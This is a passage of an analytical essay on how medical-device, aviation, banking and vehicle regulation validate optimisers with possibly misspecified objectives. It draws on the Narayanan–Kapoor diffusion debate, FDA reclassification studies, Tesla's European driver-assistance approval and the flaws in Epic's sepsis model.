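# How regulatory validation limits the use of optimisers with unvalidated objectives

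## What validation regimes check, and how an objective can be wrong

Validation means checking that a system and its specification suit the intended use. Governments require it in some industries. A company cannot sell a new heart valve or put a new airliner into service until someone has examined it for a stated purpose, and a bank that relies on a risk model must satisfy its supervisors that qualified people have tested it. These rules were developed for machines and formulas that engineers designed by hand. Increasingly, the system to be validated is an optimiser or the product of one. An optimiser searches for the outputs or actions that score best on a given measure, called its objective. A planning program does this itself when it computes the best-scoring sequence of moves. With a neural network, the search happens during training, which adjusts the network until its outputs score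 well, and the finished network generally just applies what training produced. In both cases somebody has to choose the objective, and that choice can be wrong even when everything built on it works.

A navigation app searches the road network for the route with the lowest predicted travel time. Travel time is the objective, and it is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome people care about, which here is arriving without trouble. For a small car, minimising travel time serves that outcome well enough. But the same app will send a lorry down a lane with a low bridge because the lane saves two minutes. The app is working correctly, since the lane is the fastest route. The fault is objective misspecification, a mismatch between the objective and the intended outcome, which means that a better score can do harm. Better maps and a more thorough search do not fix the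 mismatch, and they lead the app to find more lanes of that kind.

General methods make this sort of mistake easy to repeat in new domains. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), describes progress in AI methods as a ladder of generality, where each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. With machine learning, for example, a programmer only has to collect training examples instead of devising the logic for each task.

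A new field has to supply a table of past cases with a column to predict. That column is often whatever the field already records, for billing or because it was easy to count, and it becomes the objective largely by default. Checking whether it tracks the outcome people care about takes someone who knows the field, and often a follow-up of the people affected. A more general method doesn't make either easier to get, so a field can have the method long before it has any evidence about the objective. This problem is easy to miss in games. AlphaZero, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, learned chess by playing itself from little more than a description of the game, because the rules of chess define winning. A hospital's records don't define success in this way. With large language models, users don't even have to collect examples, and they can type a request without anyone having to name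 a purpose.

### Three things a checker can ask

Engineers use the term verification for checking whether a system meets its specification. For the navigation app, this means checking that it returns the fastest route. Verification is usually the easiest part of the work, because the specification defines what counts as correct.

A checker can also ask whether the specification is right, for example whether the fastest route is what these drivers need. The checker can't find that out by testing against the specification.

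A checker can also ask whether people use the system for the purpose it was validated for. For example, a lorry driver may be using an app that passed its tests for cars.

It is not always obvious whether the specification or the use is at fault, and the lorry case could be either. The distinction still matters because different people can catch each error. The maker writes the specification, and a regulator can require the maker to justify it before the product goes on sale. Use outside the checked purpose mostly comes to light after the product is on sale, in places the maker does not control, so catching it depends on postmarket monitoring, which tracks a product's performance and harms once it is in use.

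Later sections use these questions, along with the time each check took, to assess the cases. A slow check keeps both harmful and useful objectives out of use for longer.

### Medical devices, aircraft and bank models

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices and examines the riskier ones before their makers may sell them. If a company breaks the rules, the agency can send warning letters, seize products, seek injunctions and, with the Justice Department, prosecute (Sarata, 2023, *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*). The law defines a device as an article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its treatment or prevention, so whether it covers a piece of software can depend on the purpose the maker declares. Congress has also excluded some kinds of clinical support software from the definition. For products that still count as devices,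 the device's class determines how much the maker has to do.

| Class | Risk | Example | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Elastic bandage | General controls, such as registration, labelling and manufacturing standards |
| II | Moderate | Stethoscope | General controls, plus special controls for the device type |
| III | High | Silicone gel-filled breast implant | General controls, plus premarket approval |

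NIH's *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings* (2023) explains that most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission. The maker provides data showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. A device is not equivalent if it has a new intended use, or a technical difference that raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. Because the new device is judged by comparison with its predicate, it can pass with the same flawed objective if the predicate's objective was a poor stand-in for patient benefit.

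A new type of device has no predicate, so it is automatically placed in Class III regardless of its risk, according to FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*. The De Novo route gives low- and moderate-risk devices a way out of that class. The maker weighs the device's probable benefits against its probable risks when people use it as intended, and FDA staff judge the device on its own evidence. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* gives a target of 150 review days for a decision. Days spent waiting for additional information don't count towards the target, and the maker has up to 180 calendar days to supply it, so a review that meets its target can still take eleven months. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in Class III and the maker may not sell it. If the FDA grants it, the device moves to Class I or II and can serve as a predicate. The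 genetics company 23andMe used the De Novo route for a test for inherited risk of blood clots. Makers of later, similar devices can often use the 510(k), which FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) calls less burdensome. One De Novo decision about what a kind of device ought to measure can therefore shape many later reviews.

Premarket approval is the most demanding route and the normal one for Class III devices. The maker must show, usually with clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and cannot rely on its similarity to an older product.

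The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate for a new aircraft design, and each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate before anyone may legally fly it in ordinary service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency runs a similar system. The manufacturer does most of the testing and analysis. FAA engineers review the results, and the agency delegates much of that review to the manufacturer's employees. Aerospace engineers also use the terms "validation" and "verification" more narrowly than other fields do. Validation means confirming that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification means confirming that the finished system meets them. Their standards therefore give the first two questions separate names, and a software team can do its verification perfectly on a requirement that someone else got wrong.

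Banks are mostly responsible for checking, approving and monitoring the quantitative models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. Usually, staff who did not build a model test it before the bank uses it and continue testing it afterwards, while government examiners check whether the bank does this properly. American supervisors set out the practice in guidance in 2011 and issued new guidance in 2026. Guidance does not bind a bank as a statute would, but examiners who find unsafe practices can lower the bank's rating or order it to change them. Certain models that determine how much capital a bank must hold are subject to stricter rules and need a supervisor's approval before use. The 2011 guidance named two sources of model risk, errors in the model itself and the misuse of a sound model, which is close to the distinction between a bad specification and a bad use.

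Medical device law can block the sale of a product, but it applies only if the product has a declared medical purpose. Bank guidance rarely blocks a model in advance, but it applies to models the bank relies on, whatever their vendors built them for.

### The claim that safety rules slow AI down

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of methods from diffusion, the broader social process by which the use of a technology grows. They argue that AI diffuses slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, that safety is a major reason, and that regulation often enforces the limit. Their examples include the FDA's supervision of devices and the European Union's AI Act. Based partly on regimes like these, they predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks".

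Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a list of about 50 applications in which organisations make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, including criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these applications use decades-old statistics, chiefly regression on a small set of hand-picked features. More complex methods such as random forests are rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They reason that the more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to anticipate every condition it will face. Their example is Epic's sepsis model, which did far worse in hospitals than in internal testing. They also argue from self-driving cars, where each round of improvement depended on more driving in realistic conditions and safety limited how far developers could scale up between rounds.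 As a result, the feedback loop took over two decades, compared with hours for AlphaZero.

The list is good evidence that complex methods spread slowly, but weaker evidence that regulation is the cause. Courts and child-protection agencies adopted risk scores without anything like premarket review, and they still used regression, perhaps because their data sets were small or because a judge can follow a points score. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that the evidence is consistent with strong safety limits, and they ask for more empirical work on the reasons for the lag.

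New methods and bad objectives also spread at different rates. An industry whose methods are decades behind can still optimise the wrong objective, because a regression that predicts the wrong variable is as misspecified as a transformer that predicts it.

The position has since shifted a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) announced a research organisation and restated their view as four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The second is that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. The third is that existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and the fourth is that AI risks call for a broad set of defences, with society's resilience at the centre. Regulation is now one of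 several bottlenecks they name, along with professional norms, organisational inertia and political pushback.

Kapoor and colleagues are also less willing to accept the bottlenecks as they are. They agree that clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks, are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases. But they call this only the starting point, because the next question is whether drug testing can go faster. On this view, the length of a check needs its own justification. They also count resistance to self-driving cars as a case where protecting the status quo holds back progress, because they consider the cars safer than human drivers.

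The best published objection comes from the AI Futures Project, the group known for the forecast *AI 2027*. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. In the 2010s, even the boldest hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay a vendor, connect the software to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan only has to type in the plan. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a physician on its team says the figure seems right. The argument rests on the same generality that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Hardly anyone could install and run a 2010s risk predictor alone, whereas a general model can be used in almost any job without the institution's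 involvement.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, concedes that institutions adopt AI slowly, but argues that this is a fact about institutions and has little bearing on how unusual the technology is.

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the adoption figures in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished deployment from diffusion, which depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Most tasks are mundane even in a high-risk profession, and surveys of doctors who "use AI" include those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors reported using AI for help with diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor added that malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation all discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot.

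Those percentages come from the American Medical Association's survey of 1,183 physicians (AMA, 2025), which also found that the share using at least one of 15 listed kinds of AI had risen from 38% to 66% in a year. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, the AMA's summary of its 2026 survey, reports that 17% of physicians used AI for assistive diagnosis. Use of AI to summarise medical research and standards of care rose from 6% in 2023 to 13% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. Diagnosis is the use closest to the legal definition of a device, and it has grown slowly while summarising research has grown quickly. One would expect this pattern if device rules held back the uses they cover and doctors turned to uses just outside them, but the surveys cannot establish that explanation, because a doctor who asks a chatbot how to treat a patient might report it as either use.

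Usage records are harder to dismiss. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* examines how 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. The platform had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026. The growth rate means little because the first figure is so small, but the second is a large part of the profession. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the queries, mostly about treatment and management, and clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty. More than half of the physicians surveyed by Doximity, which runs a network for physicians, also said they use AI daily, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*.

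It is hard to call this slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor can still reasonably argue that the doctor makes the decision and that a second opinion is a safer use than an automated verdict. But that makes the individual doctor the safeguard instead of the regulator, and doctors often ask because the question is outside their expertise. Anupam Jena, the corresponding author of the OpenEvidence study, says there is limited information on how many doctors use AI, what they use it for and how it affects patients. The study addresses the first two questions but not the effect on patients.

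## How long approval delays a product: reclassified medical devices and driver assistance in two jurisdictions

Surveys of adoption can't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of cost, habit or a weak product. Records of medical device approvals come closer, because the FDA sometimes treats similar devices differently and sometimes reclassifies a whole device type. Most of these devices contain no optimiser, so the evidence is about review in general. Tesla's driver-assistance software, which is offered under both American and European rules, is the nearest thing to a comparison for a learned system.

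### The first device of its kind

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared the first device in a new category with the ones that followed it. The devices entered the market between 1977 and 2007, according to MDDI's *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). First entrants spent 34% longer in review than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months for a first entrant and 21 for a later one. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

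Stern found that approval times had little to do with how new the technology was. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* describes her example, the implantable defibrillator. From 1998 the FDA gave some modified models a new product code, its label for a kind of device. Their makers faced the pioneer's delay again, although reviewers had years of experience with defibrillators. The delay came from the lack of an agreed way to judge the evidence. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, FDA staff were unsure how to assess different kinds of study, and companies were unsure which data to collect. After the agency published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. They fell by 2.8 months for heart valves and 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents,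 which hold an artery open while releasing a drug.

Pioneers and followers differ in other ways, so the FDA may not be responsible for all of the 7.2 months. A follower can copy a trial design that has already worked. The FDA may also tend to publish guidance once its staff feel comfortable with a device type, in which case reviews would have sped up somewhat anyway. Still, the defibrillators are hard to explain if complexity is the main cause of delay. Part of a pioneer's wait seems to be the time it takes to settle the specification, meaning what a device of this kind has to achieve. Guidance then lets later makers reuse that specification, whether or not it is a good one, much as a 510(k) predicate does.

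The delay affects which firms enter the market as well as when they enter. Stern (2014) reported in an earlier conference summary, *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, that the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

### When the FDA moved devices to a lighter class

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened after the FDA relaxed its rules for existing device types. The FDA moved twelve types, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion devices, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. In 1996 and 1998 it moved a larger group of lower-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, and their makers no longer had to submit a 510(k).

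Companies could rarely predict when a move would come. Soft contact lenses waited about ten years, largely because the data that supported the change sat in manufacturers' confidential applications. This unpredictability helps Rogers, since it makes it less likely that firms had already changed their plans. He used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in two groups:

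effect = (reclassified devices after − before) − (control devices after − before)

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general rise in medical patents, cancels out. Rogers repeated the calculation with three sets of controls: device types with similar earlier figures, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA reclassified later. The table gives his estimates with the first set, which he prefers. Except for prices, the figures are yearly numbers per device type.

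| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 before, 11.6 more after | 16.5 before, 10.4 more after (too noisy to rule out zero) |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 before, 6.4 more after | 7.5 before, 5.4 more after |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | 32% lower |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 before, 3.0 more after | 0.14 before, 1.8 fewer after |

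Rogers used a language model to match devices to medical procedures, and the estimated fall in prices shrinks to about 14% when human coders do the matching.

FDA submissions, which are available only for the moves from Class III to II, measure entry more directly. A company that had never dealt with the FDA entered a given device type about once every fourteen years before the move and about once every two years after it. Submissions of new devices rose almost immediately from about one a year to four, too soon for new research to explain the increase. Rogers suggests that some firms had already finished products, or were selling them in Europe, but had been put off by the cost of American approval. This is about the most direct evidence of the delay that one can get. The least experienced firms increased their submissions by roughly 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

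### Was the stricter review safer?

Rogers states in his abstract that severe adverse events did not increase. For the moves from Class III to II, this is a generous reading of his estimates. Reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year from a base of one every four years, and the increase is statistically significant with the controls he prefers. The other two sets of controls give increases of about the same size, but the estimates are too noisy to rule out zero. In the body of the paper, Rogers acknowledges an "economically meaningful rise". These are raw counts, and more patients were presumably using the devices, but Rogers could link only three of the twelve device types to records of procedures, too few to work out a rate per use. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, discussing an earlier version in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, summarised the adverse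 events after these moves as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy", which still seems right.

The moves from Class II to I are more surprising, because removing premarket review was followed by fewer serious events. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71% relative to what he would otherwise have expected. The estimated drop is larger than the starting level, which is possible only because reports about the control devices were rising. Reports from people other than manufacturers also fell, and so did the rate per procedure for the devices Rogers could link to procedures. This makes it less likely that the result came from a change in the FDA's database, which began including manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as the first of these moves took effect. Recalls eventually fell by about half.

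Rogers attributes the improvement in safety to liability. In the 1990s, a company that had complied with Class II requirements could often use this as a defence when injured patients sued. Makers of Class I devices had no such defence, so they had more to lose from an unsafe design. Two of his results fit this explanation. Safety improved most at large firms, which have assets to lose, whereas small firms can escape the largest claims through bankruptcy. And when the FDA moved more than 200 further device types to Class I in 2015, the right to sue barely changed, and safety neither improved nor worsened.

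The 2015 moves are the better test, although they can't establish that liability caused the earlier gains. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the compliance defence for Class II devices in general, so some devices that stayed in Class II would also have faced more liability. That makes it harder to attribute the gains to the change of class. But if Rogers is right, premarket review can make a product less safe when the review is undemanding and also protects the maker in court. The alternative to review in his study was a strong threat of lawsuits, so we can learn little from his results about places where that threat is weak.

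They also apply mainly to old technology. Rogers estimates that reclassification stops worsening safety once a device type has been around for about 30 years (for Class III to II) or 63 years (for Class II to I). These thresholds come from straight lines fitted to scattered points, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But it makes sense that reclassification is safer for older devices, since engineers have had longer to find out how they fail. They have had little time to do this for a newly trained model.

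The FDA also chose to reclassify devices it considered lower-risk for their class, so the estimates don't carry over to an average device. Adverse event reports can miss the faults of a misspecified optimiser, because a report usually begins with somebody noticing that something went wrong, such as a spinal implant breaking inside a patient. If a risk score ranks the wrong patients first, a doctor may never know that a patient further down the list should have been at the top. Rogers's data could therefore show a perfect safety record for a product with that fault.

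For riskier and newer devices, the best evidence is more favourable to review. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town used differences between American and European device rules to estimate what buyers learn from stricter testing, and how much it delays devices and reduces the number that enter the market. In their model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy that maximises total benefit, and Europe would have gained from more testing. They also found that better monitoring after sale could increase the benefit.

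### One driving system, two regimes

With cars, Europe is stricter than the United States. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) steps in afterwards, through investigations and recalls. In the European Union, a national authority must issue a type approval before the maker can put a vehicle on the road. The Dutch authority, RDW, gave Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) its first European approval on 10 April 2026.

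The software steers, brakes and accelerates on motorways and city streets while the driver supervises. Tesla says it was trained on "billions of kilometers of real-world driving data", according to Electrek (2026), but has published little about what the training rewards. Europe's rules for systems that assist a driver who stays responsible come from UN Regulation 171, which was written under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and has been in force since September 2024.

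Tesla's product went further than the regulation. Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, wrote to RDW to object that some functions appeared to exceed even the planned amendments (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). European law has a separate route for technology that existing rules don't cover, and the maker must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. A national approval under this route is provisional. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), the Dutch decision started the procedure, and other countries can decide for themselves while the EU considers approval for the whole bloc.

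RDW spent more than 18 months on the check. *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of testing by RDW on tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW staff also examined data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, compared test cars that had the software with recent Teslas that did not, and reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. These are mostly checks on behaviour, so a regulator can do them without knowing the training objective. This is convenient with a learned system, but such checks can only find faults that appear in the conditions tested.

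The driver's role also had to be checked. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel, though they needn't be holding it. The system warns an inattentive driver and eventually locks them out temporarily. Gaze is only a proxy for attention, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. ETSC has long objected to hands-off assistance, and Electrek also raised the risk of complacency.

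### How large the gap was

The length of the European delay depends on which American release one counts from. Tesla gave a beta version to a small group of owners in October 2020. It opened the beta to every North American buyer in November 2022, and added "Supervised" to the product's name in spring 2024, soon after replacing much of its hand-written driving code with a neural network.

| American starting point | Months until the Dutch approval |
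|---|---|
| First owners receive the beta, October 2020 | About 66 |
| Any North American buyer can use it, November 2022 | About 40 |
| "Supervised" version, spring 2024 | About 24 |

The fairest estimate of the delay is 40 months, measured by when the general public could use some version of the product. RDW's testing accounts for about 18 of those months. The cause of the 22 months before it began is less clear. Tesla may have put its home market first, or judged that the older versions would not pass. European roads also required their own testing and adaptation. But RDW's testing began at about the time Regulation 171 came into force, so Tesla may have been waiting for a rule it could apply under. If so, its delay would resemble that of the pioneers in Stern's study, who lost time because nobody had settled what they had to prove.

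Tesla probably wanted approval throughout the later part of the wait. Sterling, Roy and Meijer (2026), reporting for Reuters, call wider adoption of the software central to Tesla's growth strategy, and RDW once had to respond publicly after Tesla again announced a date on which it expected approval. In the United States, Tesla itself took 25 months to expand the release from the first owners to general availability, and for part of that time it admitted owners according to a score of how safely they drove.

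RDW warns that American and European cars use different software, so the versions should not be compared one-to-one. A European buyer in 2026 therefore received a later, somewhat different version of what Americans could use in 2022, and the 40 months measure the delay in access to a product line more than to a fixed piece of software.

Most Europeans waited even longer. Finland approved the system on 11 November 2026 (Euronews, *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote*, 2026), almost four years after its general release in North America. By late November, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands in approving it (Faisal, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*, 2026). The EU committee responsible had discussed the application twice without voting, and its next meeting was moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December.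 Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) confirmed the last date. Nobody gave a reason for the changes, and such delays have no obvious safety benefit.

On 1 December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) still described the vote as only a possibility. France plans to vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). But the European Commission wants further safety changes before any EU-wide approval, Jakobi reported on 2 December in *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026).

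### What each regulator learned about harm

NHTSA learned about the beta's faults from cars that customers were already driving. From October 2020 the beta could roll through some four-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when it detected nobody nearby. Tesla's engineers had specified this behaviour, which broke traffic law. After talks with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in early 2022 to remove the feature, some 15 months after its release. A second recall, in February 2023, covered about 363,000 cars after NHTSA found that the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane or respond too slowly when the speed limit changed.

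Crashes revealed other faults. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into how the system performs in sun glare, fog and dust, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian in November 2023. A year later it opened another after dozens of reports of cars running red lights or entering the wrong lane. Since 2021 it has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, which makes such faults easier to find, but only after people have been exposed to them.

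European drivers were spared the early versions, but the long check did not resolve every problem. Until November 2026, the approved European software could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. RDW then approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in that margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10%*). On a street with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour, the car's maximum speed fell from 75 to 55. As with the rolling stops, the fault was in what the makers had decided to let the car do, and the correction came almost seven months after approval. Tesla also had to change what it told drivers. RDW announced that the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, would appear on the car's display and in its manual.

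RDW required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In June 2026, RDW stated that nearly 40,000 Dutch cars equipped with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres since approval "without any relevant incidents". It did not define "relevant" or say whether the software was switched on for all of that distance. The distance is also too short to show much about the risk of death. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving would produce about 0.12 deaths. A system several times more dangerous than average could easily cover that distance without a death.

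RDW's safety claim became more cautious. When it explained the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, after a debate in the Dutch parliament, it wrote "at least as safe".

A late adopter can sometimes offset the delay by learning from the countries that went first. RDW's published case for approval uses European driving data, and the agency regards the American version as a different product. RDW's engineers may well have designed tests around failures that NHTSA found, but the agency does not describe doing so. If American data are of little use for judging European cars, Europe has to collect its own evidence on rare crashes, and most of that will come from customers' driving.

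## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals: the same task with and without device review

Sepsis software allows a closer comparison than driver assistance, because reviewed and unreviewed products do the same job in the same country. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026). Early antibiotics help, but the early signs, such as a fever or a fast heartbeat, are common in patients who don't have sepsis. No single test settles the diagnosis, and doctors disagree about the definition. A company that trains a model to warn of sepsis must therefore decide which past patients count as having had it, and that decision sets the model's objective.

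Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many American hospitals use, released its sepsis model in 2018 without FDA review. Two smaller companies, Prenosis and Bayesian Health, later took sepsis products through that review.

### How Epic's model could spread

Congress's 2016 exclusion for clinical decision support software covers a product only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from a diagnostic test, or patterns from equipment that records signals from the body.
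2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Epic's model arguably met the first three criteria, because it read ordinary hospital records and gave its results to doctors and nurses. The fourth is harder to meet with a proprietary formula that produces a new score several times an hour, but for years the FDA had published only draft guidance on the criteria. The model also came as part of Epic's record system, so a hospital did not have to buy and connect a separate product. More than half of American hospitals came to use it, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends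 on hospital factors*.

In September 2022 the FDA published final guidance with a much narrower reading. MedTech Dive reports that, under this guidance, software that gives a risk score or a probability for a condition should count as a device. The guidance also treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, with sepsis alerts as an example, because a doctor who has to act within minutes is unlikely to check how the software reached its answer. But the guidance was not binding, and the FDA revised it in January 2026. Epic had released a second version of its model a month before the 2022 guidance, and hospitals kept adopting the model afterwards.

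### What an outside test found

Researchers at the University of Michigan published a large test of the first version in 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. They looked back at 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 33%, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

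These figures are enough to work out the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerted patients who had sepsis:

positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ share alerted = (0.066 × 0.33) ÷ 0.181 ≈ 0.12

Staff would have had to assess about eight alerted patients to find one with sepsis. This ratio overstates the benefit, because doctors had often already started treatment. The model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. According to STAT, doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off.

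### A target that depended on doctors

Epic's training label used billing codes to determine which patients had sepsis and the time when a clinician intervened to determine when it began. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind the 2021 test, called the billing definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the company and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic's results could therefore pass verification even though the specification was at fault.

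Hospitals wanted a warning about patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed, but the label identified those whose sepsis doctors had noticed and recorded. If doctors missed a patient's sepsis entirely, the training data would usually list that patient as not having it, and training would then lower the scores of similar patients.

Epic also gave the model antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score. The doctor learns nothing new from the resulting alert, but researchers testing the model may count it as a successful prediction, a problem known as label leakage.

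*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late predictions. It scored the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time with an earlier cutoff for the predictions it counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
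| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so a predictive value of 5% is about what choosing patients at random would give. The last row may slightly understate the model's performance, because the orders used as the cutoff included a blood test for lactate, which doctors also use for other reasons, and an earlier cutoff leaves the model with less information. But when Kamran and colleagues used only orders for antibiotics or fluids as the cutoff, the AUC was still just 0.55.

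The model is a poor example for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about complexity because its first version was a penalised logistic regression, one of the simpler methods in use. A label taken from billing records and an input taken from doctors' orders would cause errors in a simple model as easily as in a complex one.

The model did better in some external tests than in others, with AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). In a randomised trial in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, patients received antibiotics sooner when staff saw the alerts. Epic's director of nursing informatics discussed that study in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*. An alert can apparently speed up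 care even if its model ranks patients badly, perhaps because it prompts staff to act on a suspicion they already have.

### Epic's correction

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new model in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The company changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use.

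The consensus definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, dates from 2016. It requires a known or suspected infection and organ damage. Doctors measure the damage with the SOFA score, which grades how well six organ systems are working. A rise of two or more points counts as organ damage.

The correction worked fairly well. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate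 test or a culture, which is almost exactly the test the old model had failed.

False alarms remain a problem, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The new model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of septic patients from the test at Michigan. The reference standard still depends partly on doctors' decisions. To apply Sepsis-3 automatically, Wong and colleagues treated an infection as suspected only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the results omit cases that nobody treated.

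By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, three years after Epic had replaced it. Outsiders have little access to Epic's evidence. Wong and colleagues had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for the company's internal test results.

### Prenosis: three doctors and a narrower question

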